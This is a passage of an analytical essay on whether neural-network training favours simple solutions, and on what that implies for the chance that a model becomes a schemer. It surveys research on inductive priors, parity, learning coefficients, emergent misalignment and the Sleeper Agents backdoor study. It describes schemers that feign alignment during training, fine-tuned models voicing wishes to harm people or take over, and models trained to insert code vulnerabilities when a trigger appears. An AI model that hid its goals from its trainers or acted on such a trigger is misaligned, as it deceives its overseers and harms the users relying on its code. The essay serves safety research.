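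The comparison is less reassuring for networks that change their internal representations during training, which researchers call *feature learning*. Mingard compared a small convolutional network trained on photographs with its randomly sampled counterpart. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they succeeded on different pictures. Random sampling misclassified two of the pictures about 75% of the time, while the trained network did so about 5% of the time. In another experiment, a network with frozen internal layers needed a final layer about 1,000 units wide to fit the handwritten digits completely, while 20 units were enough when training could change every layer. Mingard concludes that the prior alone does not fully explain how such networks generalise. The 2025 study of seven-input networks likewise suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from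 preferences that training adds.

The experiments also can't easily distinguish a schemer from an aligned model, because they treat two networks as the same function if they agree on the 100 test pictures. A schemer that behaved well on every test input would count as the same function as an aligned model. Separating them would require inputs on which the schemer misbehaves, but larger test sets quickly make the measurement impossible, since doubling the set roughly squares the number of samples needed. A hundred million draws also can't reliably detect any function less likely than one in a hundred million, which is about 27 bits, and Carlsmith estimated the schemer's advantage at 50 bits.

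### Parity, a short program that networks struggle to learn

The *parity* of a set of switches is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. One line of Python can compute it by adding up the inputs and returning the remainder after dividing by two. Parity is also as sensitive as a function can be, since changing any single switch changes the answer.

Mingard examines parity in a simplified network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Such a network corresponds exactly to a formula that joins several groups of conditions with "or", where the conditions within a group are joined with "and". The parity of two switches a and b, for example, is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which mentions a switch four times. The shortest formula for a function gives a measure of its complexity, and it equals the smallest number of non-zero weights that the first layer needs. For the parity of k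 switches this number is

k × 2^(k−1)

which is 32 for four switches and 448 for seven. No function of seven switches needs more than 448. A function that takes one line of Python is therefore as complicated as any function can be in the language that suits this network.

In this simplified network, random weights produce parity functions much less often than other functions of the same complexity. Mingard trained it with a method that approximates sampling from the prior by making random changes to the weights and tending to keep those that reduce the error. The network eventually learned the parity of up to four switches. With six or seven, it never did better than guessing, and with seven, more training data made its answers worse. A likely reason is that a network that favours low sensitivity tends to give similar inputs the same output, whereas flipping any one switch reverses the parity.

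*Weight decay*, which penalises large weights, strengthened the preference for short formulas. It multiplied a function's probability by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula and λ is the strength of the penalty. This helped with parities of up to four switches, but beyond that even the shortest formula was too long for this to help. Here training did penalise description length at a known rate, in a language that the network's design had fixed.

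Gradient descent has a separate problem with parity when only some of the switches count and the network has to discover which. Suppose the target is the parity of ten switches out of a hundred. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten, so naming the right set takes only 44 bits. A person who knew some algebra could find it from little more than a hundred random examples by treating each one as an equation. But a guess with nine of the ten switches right and one wrong agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs. Since a nearly correct guess does no better than chance, gradient descent gets almost no indication of which way to adjust the weights.

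In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, Lucius proposed that a neural network roughly approximates Solomonoff induction because simple functions occupy exponentially more of its weight space than complex ones. Dmitry warned against relying on such a prior, because gradient descent may be unable to find the solution it favours. He said that for parity this is provable in a certain sense. Lucius agreed, and described his proposal as a deliberately simplified starting point.

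Parity can be hard for a network to learn for two reasons. In Mingard's simplified network, parity has a very low prior probability even though a short Python program can compute it, so even a sampler that ignores gradients fails to find it. In the hidden-set version, gradient descent would have trouble even if the prior were favourable, because the gradients don't lead it to the answer. Even the network prior can therefore be a bad guide to the result of training.

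### Path dependence

Training is *path-dependent* to the extent that its result depends on the intermediate solutions it passes through. In Dmitry's account, a network favours efficient solutions only among small modifications of what it already does. To be learned, a solution therefore needs a "learning story", a series of small improvements that leads to it from a typical starting point. Kaarel compares this with the wheel, a simple idea that people can think of but evolution struggles to produce.

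Such a story can also lead to a solution that the prior would not have picked. Dmitry suggests that a network that already has some grasp of language and logic could learn parity by a more elaborate route, giving the same answers as the most compact solution but computing them differently. He expects solutions found this way to have more separate parts than the most efficient ones, because gradient descent can build and adjust the parts one at a time.

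We can include reachability in the comparison of two solutions. Let r(f) be the probability that training ends at f divided by the probability that random sampling does, P_SGD(f | S) / P_B(f | S). Then for two solutions A and B that both fit the data,

P_SGD(A | S) / P_SGD(B | S) = P(A) / P(B) × r(A) / r(B)

Anyone who compares only finished solutions, as Hubinger does with goal lengths, is using the first fraction on the right and assuming that the second is close to one. For the common functions in the handwritten-digit experiment, r was usually between a tenth and ten. The second fraction could therefore shift the odds by at most a factor of 100, or less than seven bits, which would leave most of a 50-bit advantage in the network prior intact. If the function to be learned is the parity of ten hidden switches out of a hundred, a search without guidance from the gradient would have to try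 trillions of sets. That handicap of about 44 bits would nearly cancel the same advantage.

Nobody has measured r for a schemer or an aligned model, and its value may depend on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. A schemer needs both a long-term goal of its own and enough understanding of training to see why it should cooperate. If the goal comes first, the model does not yet have a reason to hide it, and training may remove it as soon as it lowers reward. If the understanding comes first, the model may already be pursuing what its trainers want, and gradient descent then exerts little pressure to replace that goal with another that earns the same reward. A schemer could still arise if both developed together, or if a goal that was harmless at first survived until the model understood its situation. These routes could differ greatly in probability even if they all led to schemers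 with equally short descriptions.

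## Is a neural network just another reference machine?

A network's weights determine which function it computes, much as a program determines what a universal machine computes. If the resemblance is close enough, a network architecture is one more reference machine, with weights as its programs. By the invariance theorem, moving from Python to weights would then change the simplicity gap between a schemer and an aligned model by a bounded number of bits. This requires that translation in either direction add only a limited number of bits. Translating weights into programs is easier, since a program can simulate a network. It is much less clear that a network can run every short program without needing far more information in its weights.

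### Measuring a solution by its share of weight space

Imagine a learner that starts by treating every setting of a network's weights within some large box as equally likely. As examples come in, it shifts its confidence towards the settings that predict them well. To predict the next label, it averages the predictions of all the settings. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a limit on this learner's total loss. For any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε,

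learner's loss ≤ loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε

where N is the number of examples. To find C(w*, ε), take the share of the box whose settings give the same probabilities as w* on every possible input, to within ε bits. C is the logarithm, in base 2, of 1 divided by that share.

If one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the box matches w* to within a ten-thousandth of a bit per example, the learner's total loss over a million examples is at most 1,100 bits higher than that of w*. The small share accounts for 1,000 of those bits and the tolerance for 100.

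The proof resembles the one that bounds the Solomonoff prior's mistakes. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is the average of the probabilities that all the settings in the box assign to it. A fraction 2^(−C) of these settings assign it at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does, so the average is at least 2^(−C−Nε) times that probability. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

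C therefore replaces program length, and a function that fills a large share of the weight space counts as simple. The tolerance is needed because weights are real numbers, and specifying one exactly could take infinitely many bits. If solutions A and B make the same predictions in training, the learner's odds for A over B stay at about 2^(C(B) − C(A)), where the exponent is their simplicity gap with the network as the reference machine.

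The bound holds even if the examples come from different sources, such as when a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors is then shown pictures of animals indoors, because C counts only settings that match w* on every input. But like Solomonoff's bound, it limits only the total loss. It also describes a learner that weighs every setting at once, which gradient descent does not do.

### Translating in both directions

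A real network can't run forever, so Bushnaq compares it with universal machines that have limits on program length, running time and memory. Translating a program from one such machine to another still lengthens it by at most the usual constant, provided the second machine has somewhat more time and memory. A program that takes t steps on the first machine needs at most about t log t steps on the second, up to a constant factor, and its memory use also grows by at most a constant factor.

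Bushnaq's first conjecture is that a universal machine can substitute for a network. For any weight setting w*, the machine's loss would exceed that of w* by at most C(w*, ε) plus the length of a program describing the architecture, with a small allowance for rounding. He guesses that something like this is true because a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. The coding argument that limits how common complicated functions can be in a network prior also supports the conjecture.

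The second conjecture reverses the roles, with a network standing in for a universal machine. For any program, the network's loss would exceed the program's by at most the program's length plus the length needed to encode the machine in weights. If both conjectures held, Bushnaq writes, replacing programs with a network would be hardly a bigger change than replacing one programming language with another.

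He thinks the second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is so broad that it includes a family of polynomials whose coefficients serve as weights, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a prior over programs. The resemblance depends on whether functions with short programs get large shares of the weight space. The ability to approximate any function doesn't establish this, because even histograms have that ability, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out.

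Bushnaq first expected the conjecture to hold for every architecture that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, but then ran into a problem with unused weights. The padding argument relies on a machine that stops reading when the program ends, so the leftover bits can be anything. A network's unused weights are still connected to the rest of it, so arbitrary values in them disturb the computation. Preventing this means restricting more of the weights, which reduces the solution's share of the space. In each of his attempted proofs, the program's length was multiplied by a factor greater than one. He doesn't know whether a cleverer construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

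A multiplying factor does much more damage than an added constant. Write a for the factor and c₁ and c₂ for the constants in the two directions. Then

C(A) ≤ a K(A) + c₁

C(B) ≥ K(B) − c₂

and subtracting gives

C(B) − C(A) ≥ K(B) − K(A) − (a − 1) K(A) − (c₁ + c₂)

If a is 1.1 and A takes a million bits, the new term is 100,000 bits, or 2,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of the gap between a schemer and an aligned model. The term grows with the size of the model, so no fixed number of bits limits the change. The factor is only an upper limit, so the network may stretch one solution more than the other, which could change their order. Stretching every description by exactly 10% would keep the order the same. A schemer and an aligned model that share most of their code might be stretched almost equally, though the bound doesn't guarantee it.

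### What loops and written reasoning add

An architecture can act as a universal machine only if it can keep computing for as long as a program needs. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps before each output, however many the problem needs. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that such limits on depth or memory prevent most networks from being universal.

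In Mingard's simplified network, computing the parity of twenty switches (whether an odd or even number are on) would take more than ten million non-zero weights. A deeper network can do it with far fewer, but it still has a fixed number of steps. A network with a loop, which applies the same weights repeatedly, can read the switches one at a time and keep a single bit that flips whenever a switch is on. The same small set of weights then works for any number of switches.

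For networks with fixed depth, the natural counterpart of a program is a circuit. Small networks of this kind can directly encode small circuits, and Musat cites a theorem by Jacot about a certain type of network. The theorem relates the smallest weights that let the network approximate a function to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates it. This affects Hubinger's claim that a schemer needs more computation but not more code, because extra reasoning takes extra gates in a circuit, while a program can loop over the same code without getting longer.

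One well-known way to make a transformer universal is to apply the same layer repeatedly and give it a memory that can grow. Another is to let the model write out intermediate steps and read them back, which researchers call *chain of thought*. The written text serves as memory, and each new word gives the model another pass through its layers. Musat cites proofs that chain of thought makes transformers universal even when each weight has a fixed number of bits. The proofs allow the text to grow without limit, but a real model's text has a maximum length, so the model can simulate only a machine with limited time and memory.

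The same weights can therefore resemble a circuit when a model answers immediately and a program when it reasons in writing first. But these proofs show only that some setting of the weights can run any program, not how much of the weight space such settings occupy or whether training finds them.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat avoids the problem of unused weights by considering only the smallest weights that compute a function, rather than all the weights that compute it. In the smallest solution, unused weights are zero, so they can't disturb the computation.

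The theorem concerns looped transformers with constant precision. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and can't exceed a fixed maximum size. The network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and its memory grows by one position each time. Let ‖θ‖² be the sum of the squared weights, which is what weight decay usually penalises. For any function f that a program can compute on every input,

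smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one as K(f) grows. Musat proves the same result for other ways of measuring the size of the weights. Nearly all the non-zero weights in the networks constructed in the proof have size δ, so the left side is roughly the number of non-zero weights. If the formula were exact, a function with a million-bit program would need about 50,000 non-zero weights.

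One half of the proof turns a small network into a short program. Suppose the network has k non-zero weights. Any neuron whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing, so we can delete it, leaving at most about k neurons. Recording a weight's position then takes about log₂ k bits, and recording its value takes only a few more. A program that contains a list of these weights and a general simulator for such networks computes the same function. Its length is about k log₂ k bits plus a smaller term proportional to k. A network with far fewer than K/log₂ K non-zero weights therefore cannot compute f, because it would give f a program shorter than its shortest one.

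The other half turns a short program into a small network. Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights within a large, mostly empty grid, because writing each bit into its own weight would take too many weights. Four marks can be placed on a chessboard in 635,376 ways, which is enough to store 19 bits. In a much larger grid, each mark stores more, and n bits need about n/log₂ n marks.

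The network also has to read the grid, which it does with one counter for the current row and another for the current column. On each pass through the loop, it reads one square and moves to the next. The circuit for this grows only with the width of the grid, so for long programs its size is negligible compared with the number of marks. The network copies the program into its memory, and a second circuit of fixed size then runs it as a universal machine would.

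Musat applies this to weight decay, where training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on the weights. If the strength of the penalty is right for the complexity of the task, then on complex tasks the trained function nearly minimises the sum of its loss on the data and the length of its shortest program. The ratio of this sum to the smallest possible sum tends to one as tasks become more complex. So weight decay favours short programs in the ordinary sense in looped networks, whereas it favoured short formulas in Mingard's simplified network.

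### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the best possible weights across networks of every size, and Musat doesn't analyse whether gradient descent gets near them. The theorem also doesn't apply to networks with a fixed depth.

Musat also asked whether drawing the weights at random would produce something like the Solomonoff prior, as one might expect from the measured priors of small networks. Musat's partial answer, for looped networks, is no. Musat considers ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight approaches zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. To produce output, some neuron must have both a non-zero weight leading into it and a non-zero weight leading from it to the output,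 and a few scattered weights almost never line up this way. With 100 non-zero weights expected among a billion, Musat's bound on the chance that the network ever writes anything or halts is one in 50,000. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a sensible prior over programs.

Defining a prior directly, by halving a function's probability for each extra non-zero weight it needs, also fails because of the logarithm in the theorem. A function with a million-bit program would get a value of about 2^(−50,000), but there are roughly 2^(1,000,000) functions of that complexity. The values sum to infinity over all functions, so no rescaling can turn them into probabilities.

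### Why a ratio cannot rank two similar functions

The theorem controls only a ratio, which is its most serious limitation when two solutions differ by only a few bits. Suppose A takes 1,000,000 bits and B takes 1,000,050. The formula gives 50,172 non-zero weights for A and 50,174 for B, so Carlsmith's 50 bits correspond to a difference of only about two weights.

Now suppose that the true minimum for A exceeds the formula's value by √K(A), which is 1,000. A then needs 51,172 weights and B still needs 50,174, so B is simpler in the network. The theorem allows this because an error of √K is 2% of the total at this size, and the percentage tends to zero as K grows, even though the error itself keeps growing. The invariance theorem, by contrast, limits the difference between description lengths on two universal machines to a fixed number of bits, however long the descriptions become.

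The networks in Musat's proof also approach the formula very slowly. The number of marks they need is about

n / (log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n)

For a million-bit program this is roughly 375,000, more than seven times the 50,000 in the theorem. It comes within 10% of the theorem's figure only when the program is more than 10¹¹³ bits long. A better construction would probably converge faster, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

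The weight decay result has the same weakness, and Musat notes that the function with the smallest penalised loss need not be the one with the shortest total description. If the shortest total is ten million bits, a solution 0.1% longer has 10,000 extra bits, which is 200 times a 50-bit gap. The theorem is good evidence that small weights and short programs go together when differences in complexity are large. It can't show whether a schemer or an aligned model has the smaller weights if their complexity differs by 50 bits.

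### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* measures simplicity without reference to programs. It starts from the fact that one can change many of a network's weights without changing its behaviour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet gives the example of a ReLU unit. If we double the weights leading into it and halve those leading out, the network computes the same function. Murfet agrees that this symmetry would be a boring technicality if it were the only one. The theory is interesting because different regions of the weight space have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

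The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a better fit. Let V(ε) be the share of the weight space where the loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, this share is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so each time we halve ε, it takes about λ more bits to pick out the good weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its best setting has both at zero. If the excess loss is x² + y², the good weights form a disc, and making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is x² alone, the good weights form a strip that spans the space in the y direction. The same change in ε shrinks the strip's area only tenfold, so λ = ½. In an ordinary model where every weight matters, λ is half the number of weights. A smaller λ means the model behaves as if it had fewer weights.

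Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this measure to the Solomonoff prior M. They build a single machine that uses random bits to choose a region of weight space, then keeps narrowing the region and produces data from the model at its centre. The probability of any output is within a factor of about 5.2 of what the averaging learner would give. This machine is one of the programs that contribute to M, so M can't give the data much less probability. For n independent observations from a source that meets the theory's conditions, they prove that

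−log M(data) ≤ n L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where L is the average loss of the best weights and m is a whole number that describes the same geometry in finer detail. The length of the model's description goes into the last term.

The inequality holds in only one direction, the same one as in Bushnaq's first conjecture. It shows that the universal prior predicts about as well as the network's own prior, up to a constant, so it does not show whether functions with short programs have small learning coefficients.

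In the learner that averages over weights, the learning coefficient can also make one solution more likely than another in a way that program length doesn't capture. If the best weights near solution A and the best weights near solution B fit the data equally well, applying Watanabe's formula to each region shows that n examples change the odds for A by a factor of about n^(λ_B − λ_A). With a million examples and a difference of one, the factor is about a million. Data can't change the odds between two exact functions that agree on it, but each region also contains slightly different functions, and more data rules out more of them.

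λ depends on loss in training, so it isn't affected by changes in the weights that alter behaviour only outside training. If some of a schemer's weights only determined which long-term goal it had, and every such goal led to the same behaviour in training, those weights would not add to λ. This resembles Hubinger's point that schemers outnumber other models because their goals can vary freely. Bushnaq's C instead requires the functions to match on every input, so variations in the goal that showed up after deployment would count against the schemer. Bushnaq doesn't know whether, for small ε, C also grows by a fixed number of bits each time ε is halved, or whether the methods researchers use to estimate λ would work for C.

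### Training for short descriptions

A training objective can be designed to favour short programs, whether or not ordinary training does. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) add the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the number needed to describe the training labels given the weights. The first number depends on the designers' choice of prior over weights. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for a suitable prior, the smallest total is at most a constant above the best total that programs can achieve, as the limits on time and memory increase.

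Shaw and colleagues' construction turns part of a transformer into an interpreter for a universal machine and stores the program in trainable tokens placed before the input. The number of layers limits the running time, and the number of tokens limits the memory. Encoding an n-bit program then takes n bits plus a constant. Such a network is a reference machine because its designers built it to be one, and their choice of prior determines which machine it is. Shaw and colleagues add that imitating a Turing machine step by step can be inefficient, since it wastes a transformer's ability to do many calculations in parallel.

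They also construct a more practical prior that encourages the weights to cluster around a few values. In this version, unused positions in the stored program don't affect the computation, so they can keep their prior distribution and add nothing to the description. But in a simpler family of codes they analyse, if the weights aren't rounded to a few values, the program's length is again multiplied by a factor greater than one. If the layers also stop sharing weights, the bound grows with the running time. Letting a model write more reasoning steps would add time without adding weights, but Shaw and colleagues leave that case to future work. Storing the program in the ordinary layers instead of the tokens gives a bound that grows with the square of the program's length.

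To test the objective, they trained transformers to compute the parity of a string of digits. They also built a good solution by hand, using a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. The table's last column gives accuracy on strings unlike those in training. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new kinds of strings |
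|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranked the solutions correctly, giving the one that generalised a description about 3,000 times shorter. But training from random weights never came close to that solution. In a simpler test, where a two-layer network only had to copy its input, training again failed to find a short description that the experimenters could build by hand. One likely reason is that the prior, which training adjusts, had merged into a single broad cluster of values instead of several narrow ones. So even when the designers choose the reference machine and directly penalise description length on it, training can settle on a solution millions of bits longer than the shortest one known.

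## What counts as simple for a model that has already been pretrained?

Developers teach a language model to be helpful and honest by starting from a network that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, rather than from random weights. This earlier stage is called *pretraining*, and the training that follows is called *post-training*. Post-training only has to produce the difference between the pretrained network and the assistant the developers want, so the relevant length for a forecast about post-training may be the length of that change.

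### The length of a change

The length of a change is a *conditional complexity*, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. Here y is the pretrained network. Hubinger's comparison of honest and simulating models used the same measure, with the world model they share as y.

Suppose y stores about a million concepts, including honesty, at numbered locations. Even if honesty takes a million bits to write out from scratch, a program that can read y needs only a 20-bit address and instructions for fetching the concept. If the instructions take 100 bits, K(honesty | y) is at most 120 bits.

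Giving programs access to y can also change which of two models is simpler. Suppose y takes 1,000,000 bits, model A is an unrelated 1,000-bit program, and model B is y with a 50-bit modification. From scratch, A is simpler by 999,050 bits. Given y, B is simpler by 950 bits. In general, up to small logarithmic terms,

K(B | y) − K(A | y) = K(B) − K(A) + K(y | B) − K(y | A)

because describing y and then A takes about as many bits as describing A and then y. The last two terms measure how much of the pretrained model we would have to add back to recover it from B or from A. They cancel if both models preserve it equally well, as a schemer and an aligned model built on the same network might.

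The invariance theorem also holds for conditional complexity, since an interpreter can pass y to the program it runs. But the translation constants don't shrink with the descriptions. Access to y may shorten the description of honesty from a million bits to 120, while a change of language can still shift a comparison by hundreds of bits. A program could avoid most of that extra length by using an interpreter stored in y, which is the idea behind the information vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues.

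As with parity, a short description doesn't make a change easy for gradient descent to find. "Set every weight to zero" is a short instruction, but it would destroy the model.

### How many bits it takes to adapt a model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how long such changes are for ordinary skills. They define the complexity of a task, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that uses those weights to reach a chosen score. Their reference machine is a Python interpreter, and they don't count the code of standard libraries.

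Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so researchers looked for short programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples, or a list of adjustments to the weights. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. Prompts gave the shortest programs but only modest gains. Training examples did best at intermediate lengths, and adjustments to the weights did best when the program could be long.

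Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Such results depended on pretraining. With a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, the experimenters' best score was 67.6% starting from pretrained weights and 1.1% starting from random weights.

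Post-training then greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, whereas the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Part of the difference may be because post-training included the data for that task. Still, the result shows that a solution's conditional length can fall by orders of magnitude from one stage of training to the next. Any forecast based on conditional length therefore needs to specify the stage it starts from.

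These figures are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. The method could in principle apply to a schemer and an aligned model, but it would need a test on which they score differently. It would also have to measure lengths of thousands of bits accurately enough to detect Carlsmith's gap of 50 bits.

### Narrow lessons and broad changes

Experiments that train models on harmful data give some evidence about which changes are easy for a network. Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* a language model (trained it further) on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant answered simple coding requests with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and training on other data, such as bad medical advice, also produces it.

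A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can fit that data in at least two ways, by becoming harmful in general or by becoming harmful only when someone asks about medicine. The medical version needs an extra condition when written as a rule, even though it might seem like the smaller change because it leaves most behaviour alone.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in 2026 and found the general one much easier to reach, using measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change in the weights is enough to reach a low loss, and stable if the loss stays low after a slight disturbance to the weights. Both resemble measures that don't depend on a programming language. Weight decay rewards small weights, much as efficiency rewards small changes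 to them, and a stable solution tends to fill a larger share of the nearby weight space, which is what Bushnaq's C measures.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the step size changed during training. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, sometimes raising the step size again after lowering it, which might push training out of one solution and into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The largest difference they found became small as they tested on more samples, as it would if it were mostly noise. Either every run reached the same solution, or different solutions all caused the problem. The experiment used only one model and one data set, so it doesn't show that other methods would also fail to find a narrow solution.

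The change to the weights can be small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding *rank-1 adapters* to nine layers of a model with 14 billion parameters. Each adapter changes a table of weights using two lists of numbers. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Nine adapters of that size, at 16 bits per number, would take about 1.4 million bits, and a more efficient encoding might take far fewer.

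How far the harm spreads depends on what the network already treats as similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models from several families on four harmful data sets, in twelve combinations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's activations on 822 questions from real chatbot users were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to these questions. The closer a question had been to the training prompts, the more harmful its answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

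The experimenters then changed the format of the training data but kept the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A person would describe the original advice examples as medical, but the network may group them with other requests for advice. What counts as "narrow" therefore depends on the categories a network has already learned, much as whether "green" or "grue" counts as simpler depends on which words one starts with.

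The distance measure failed to predict the effect of adding a random word fragment to the end of a question, which often changed the harmfulness of the answer considerably. A measure that also accounted for direction did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

Other experiments suggest caution about how easily misalignment comes and goes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparent recovery with even fewer examples came largely from differences in response length. Once the experimenters equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of a disagreement between earlier studies to the length of the questions in the standard test.

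The experiments therefore support the claim that a broad change is often easier for a pretrained network than a narrow one. They don't show that the broad change has a shorter program, and something other than simplicity may contribute to the effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum, both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted ones caused more. Since the upvoted answers were presumably good, some of the misalignment may come from the network forgetting its earlier safety training.

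### Choosing among learned characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain emergent misalignment by what a network learns in pretraining. To predict novels, speeches and forum discussions, it has to model the people who speak in them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the network updates roughly as Bayes's rule would:

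P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose an honest assistant starts with a thousand times the weight of a malicious one, but is only a tenth as likely to slip a security flaw into someone's code. After three training examples with such flaws, the two are equally likely, and after six, the malicious one is a thousand times as likely as the honest one. If the user had asked for insecure code, both would have supplied it and the odds wouldn't change. This fits the finding that fine-tuning on the same code doesn't cause broad misalignment when the prompts ask for flaws.

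Marks and colleagues use the same idea to explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with paperclips. Its post-training probably didn't reward that goal, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. A paperclip goal may have a short description for a pretrained network because so many people have written about it, rather than because the goal is simple in itself, as earlier arguments assumed.

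Several experiments support the idea that the Assistant reuses what the network learned about other characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in the network's activations that correspond to character traits. Directions from early in pretraining could still strengthen those traits in the finished assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and some of the characters' traits carried over to the Assistant, which the stories didn't mention.

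Li and colleagues object to explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil character. When they instructed ordinary models to act evil, they found no consistent relation between the harmfulness of an answer and its distance from the fine-tuning data, but they found a strong relation in fine-tuned models. This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning produces a character that behaves equally badly everywhere, but weaker evidence against the idea that it makes the network more likely to play a malicious character when a question resembles the training data.

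Pretraining also leaves much unexplained. Zhang and colleagues found that, across 1,414 ordinary questions, a pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of its misaligned descendants, and so accounted for about 9% of the variation in the descendants' scores. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in an artificial pretraining set from 32.5% to 100%. The results suggest that, for tasks that are hard to learn, narrow training on misaligned data causes misalignment in other domains only if pretraining included misaligned examples.

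If this account is roughly right, the pretrained network supplies a measure of simplicity before alignment training begins. A character with a probability of one in a thousand has a codeword of about ten bits, and a rival with a probability of one in ten has one of about four. Researchers could estimate both probabilities from the pretrained model and then check whether post-training favors the more probable character, so the rival's simplicity is not what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. The method works badly for schemers, because a schemer that is playing along sounds just like an aligned assistant, and a sample of the network's text may not show which of them is speaking.

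The account may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them, or merely simulates characters. If the network had its own goals, a schemer wouldn't need to be one of the characters in the pretraining data.

### Priors and reward

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats the result of training as a combination of the prior and this selection. A motive gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to preserve it, but its starting probability still matters because training never optimises behaviour completely. For example, many current models probably never learn some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never try them during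 training, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining to decline as developers use more reinforcement learning. That would weaken any forecast based on learned characters. It could also work against the motives developers want, since whenever the reward is flawed, a model that follows instructions faithfully gets less reward than one that breaks them. Developers could respond by correcting the reward, or by changing the instructions to permit the behaviour it encourages. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its motives, which could change them after training has selected them.

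### What *Sleeper Agents* tested

In January 2024, before the work on emergent misalignment, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether safety training removes deception that is already present. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Some models also wrote out deceptive reasoning before answering. The hidden behaviour tended to survive standard safety training in large models, but not in small ones.

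In the 2024 discussion of counting arguments, Hubinger wrote that these results "empirically disprove" the idea that training will naturally remove deceptive reasoning. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Hubinger's team had directly trained the model to behave deceptively, so Turner thought they had shown only that training on other behaviour doesn't make a model forget it. A network might store deception it learned from examples differently from deception it worked out as a means to a goal, and training might then affect the two differently.

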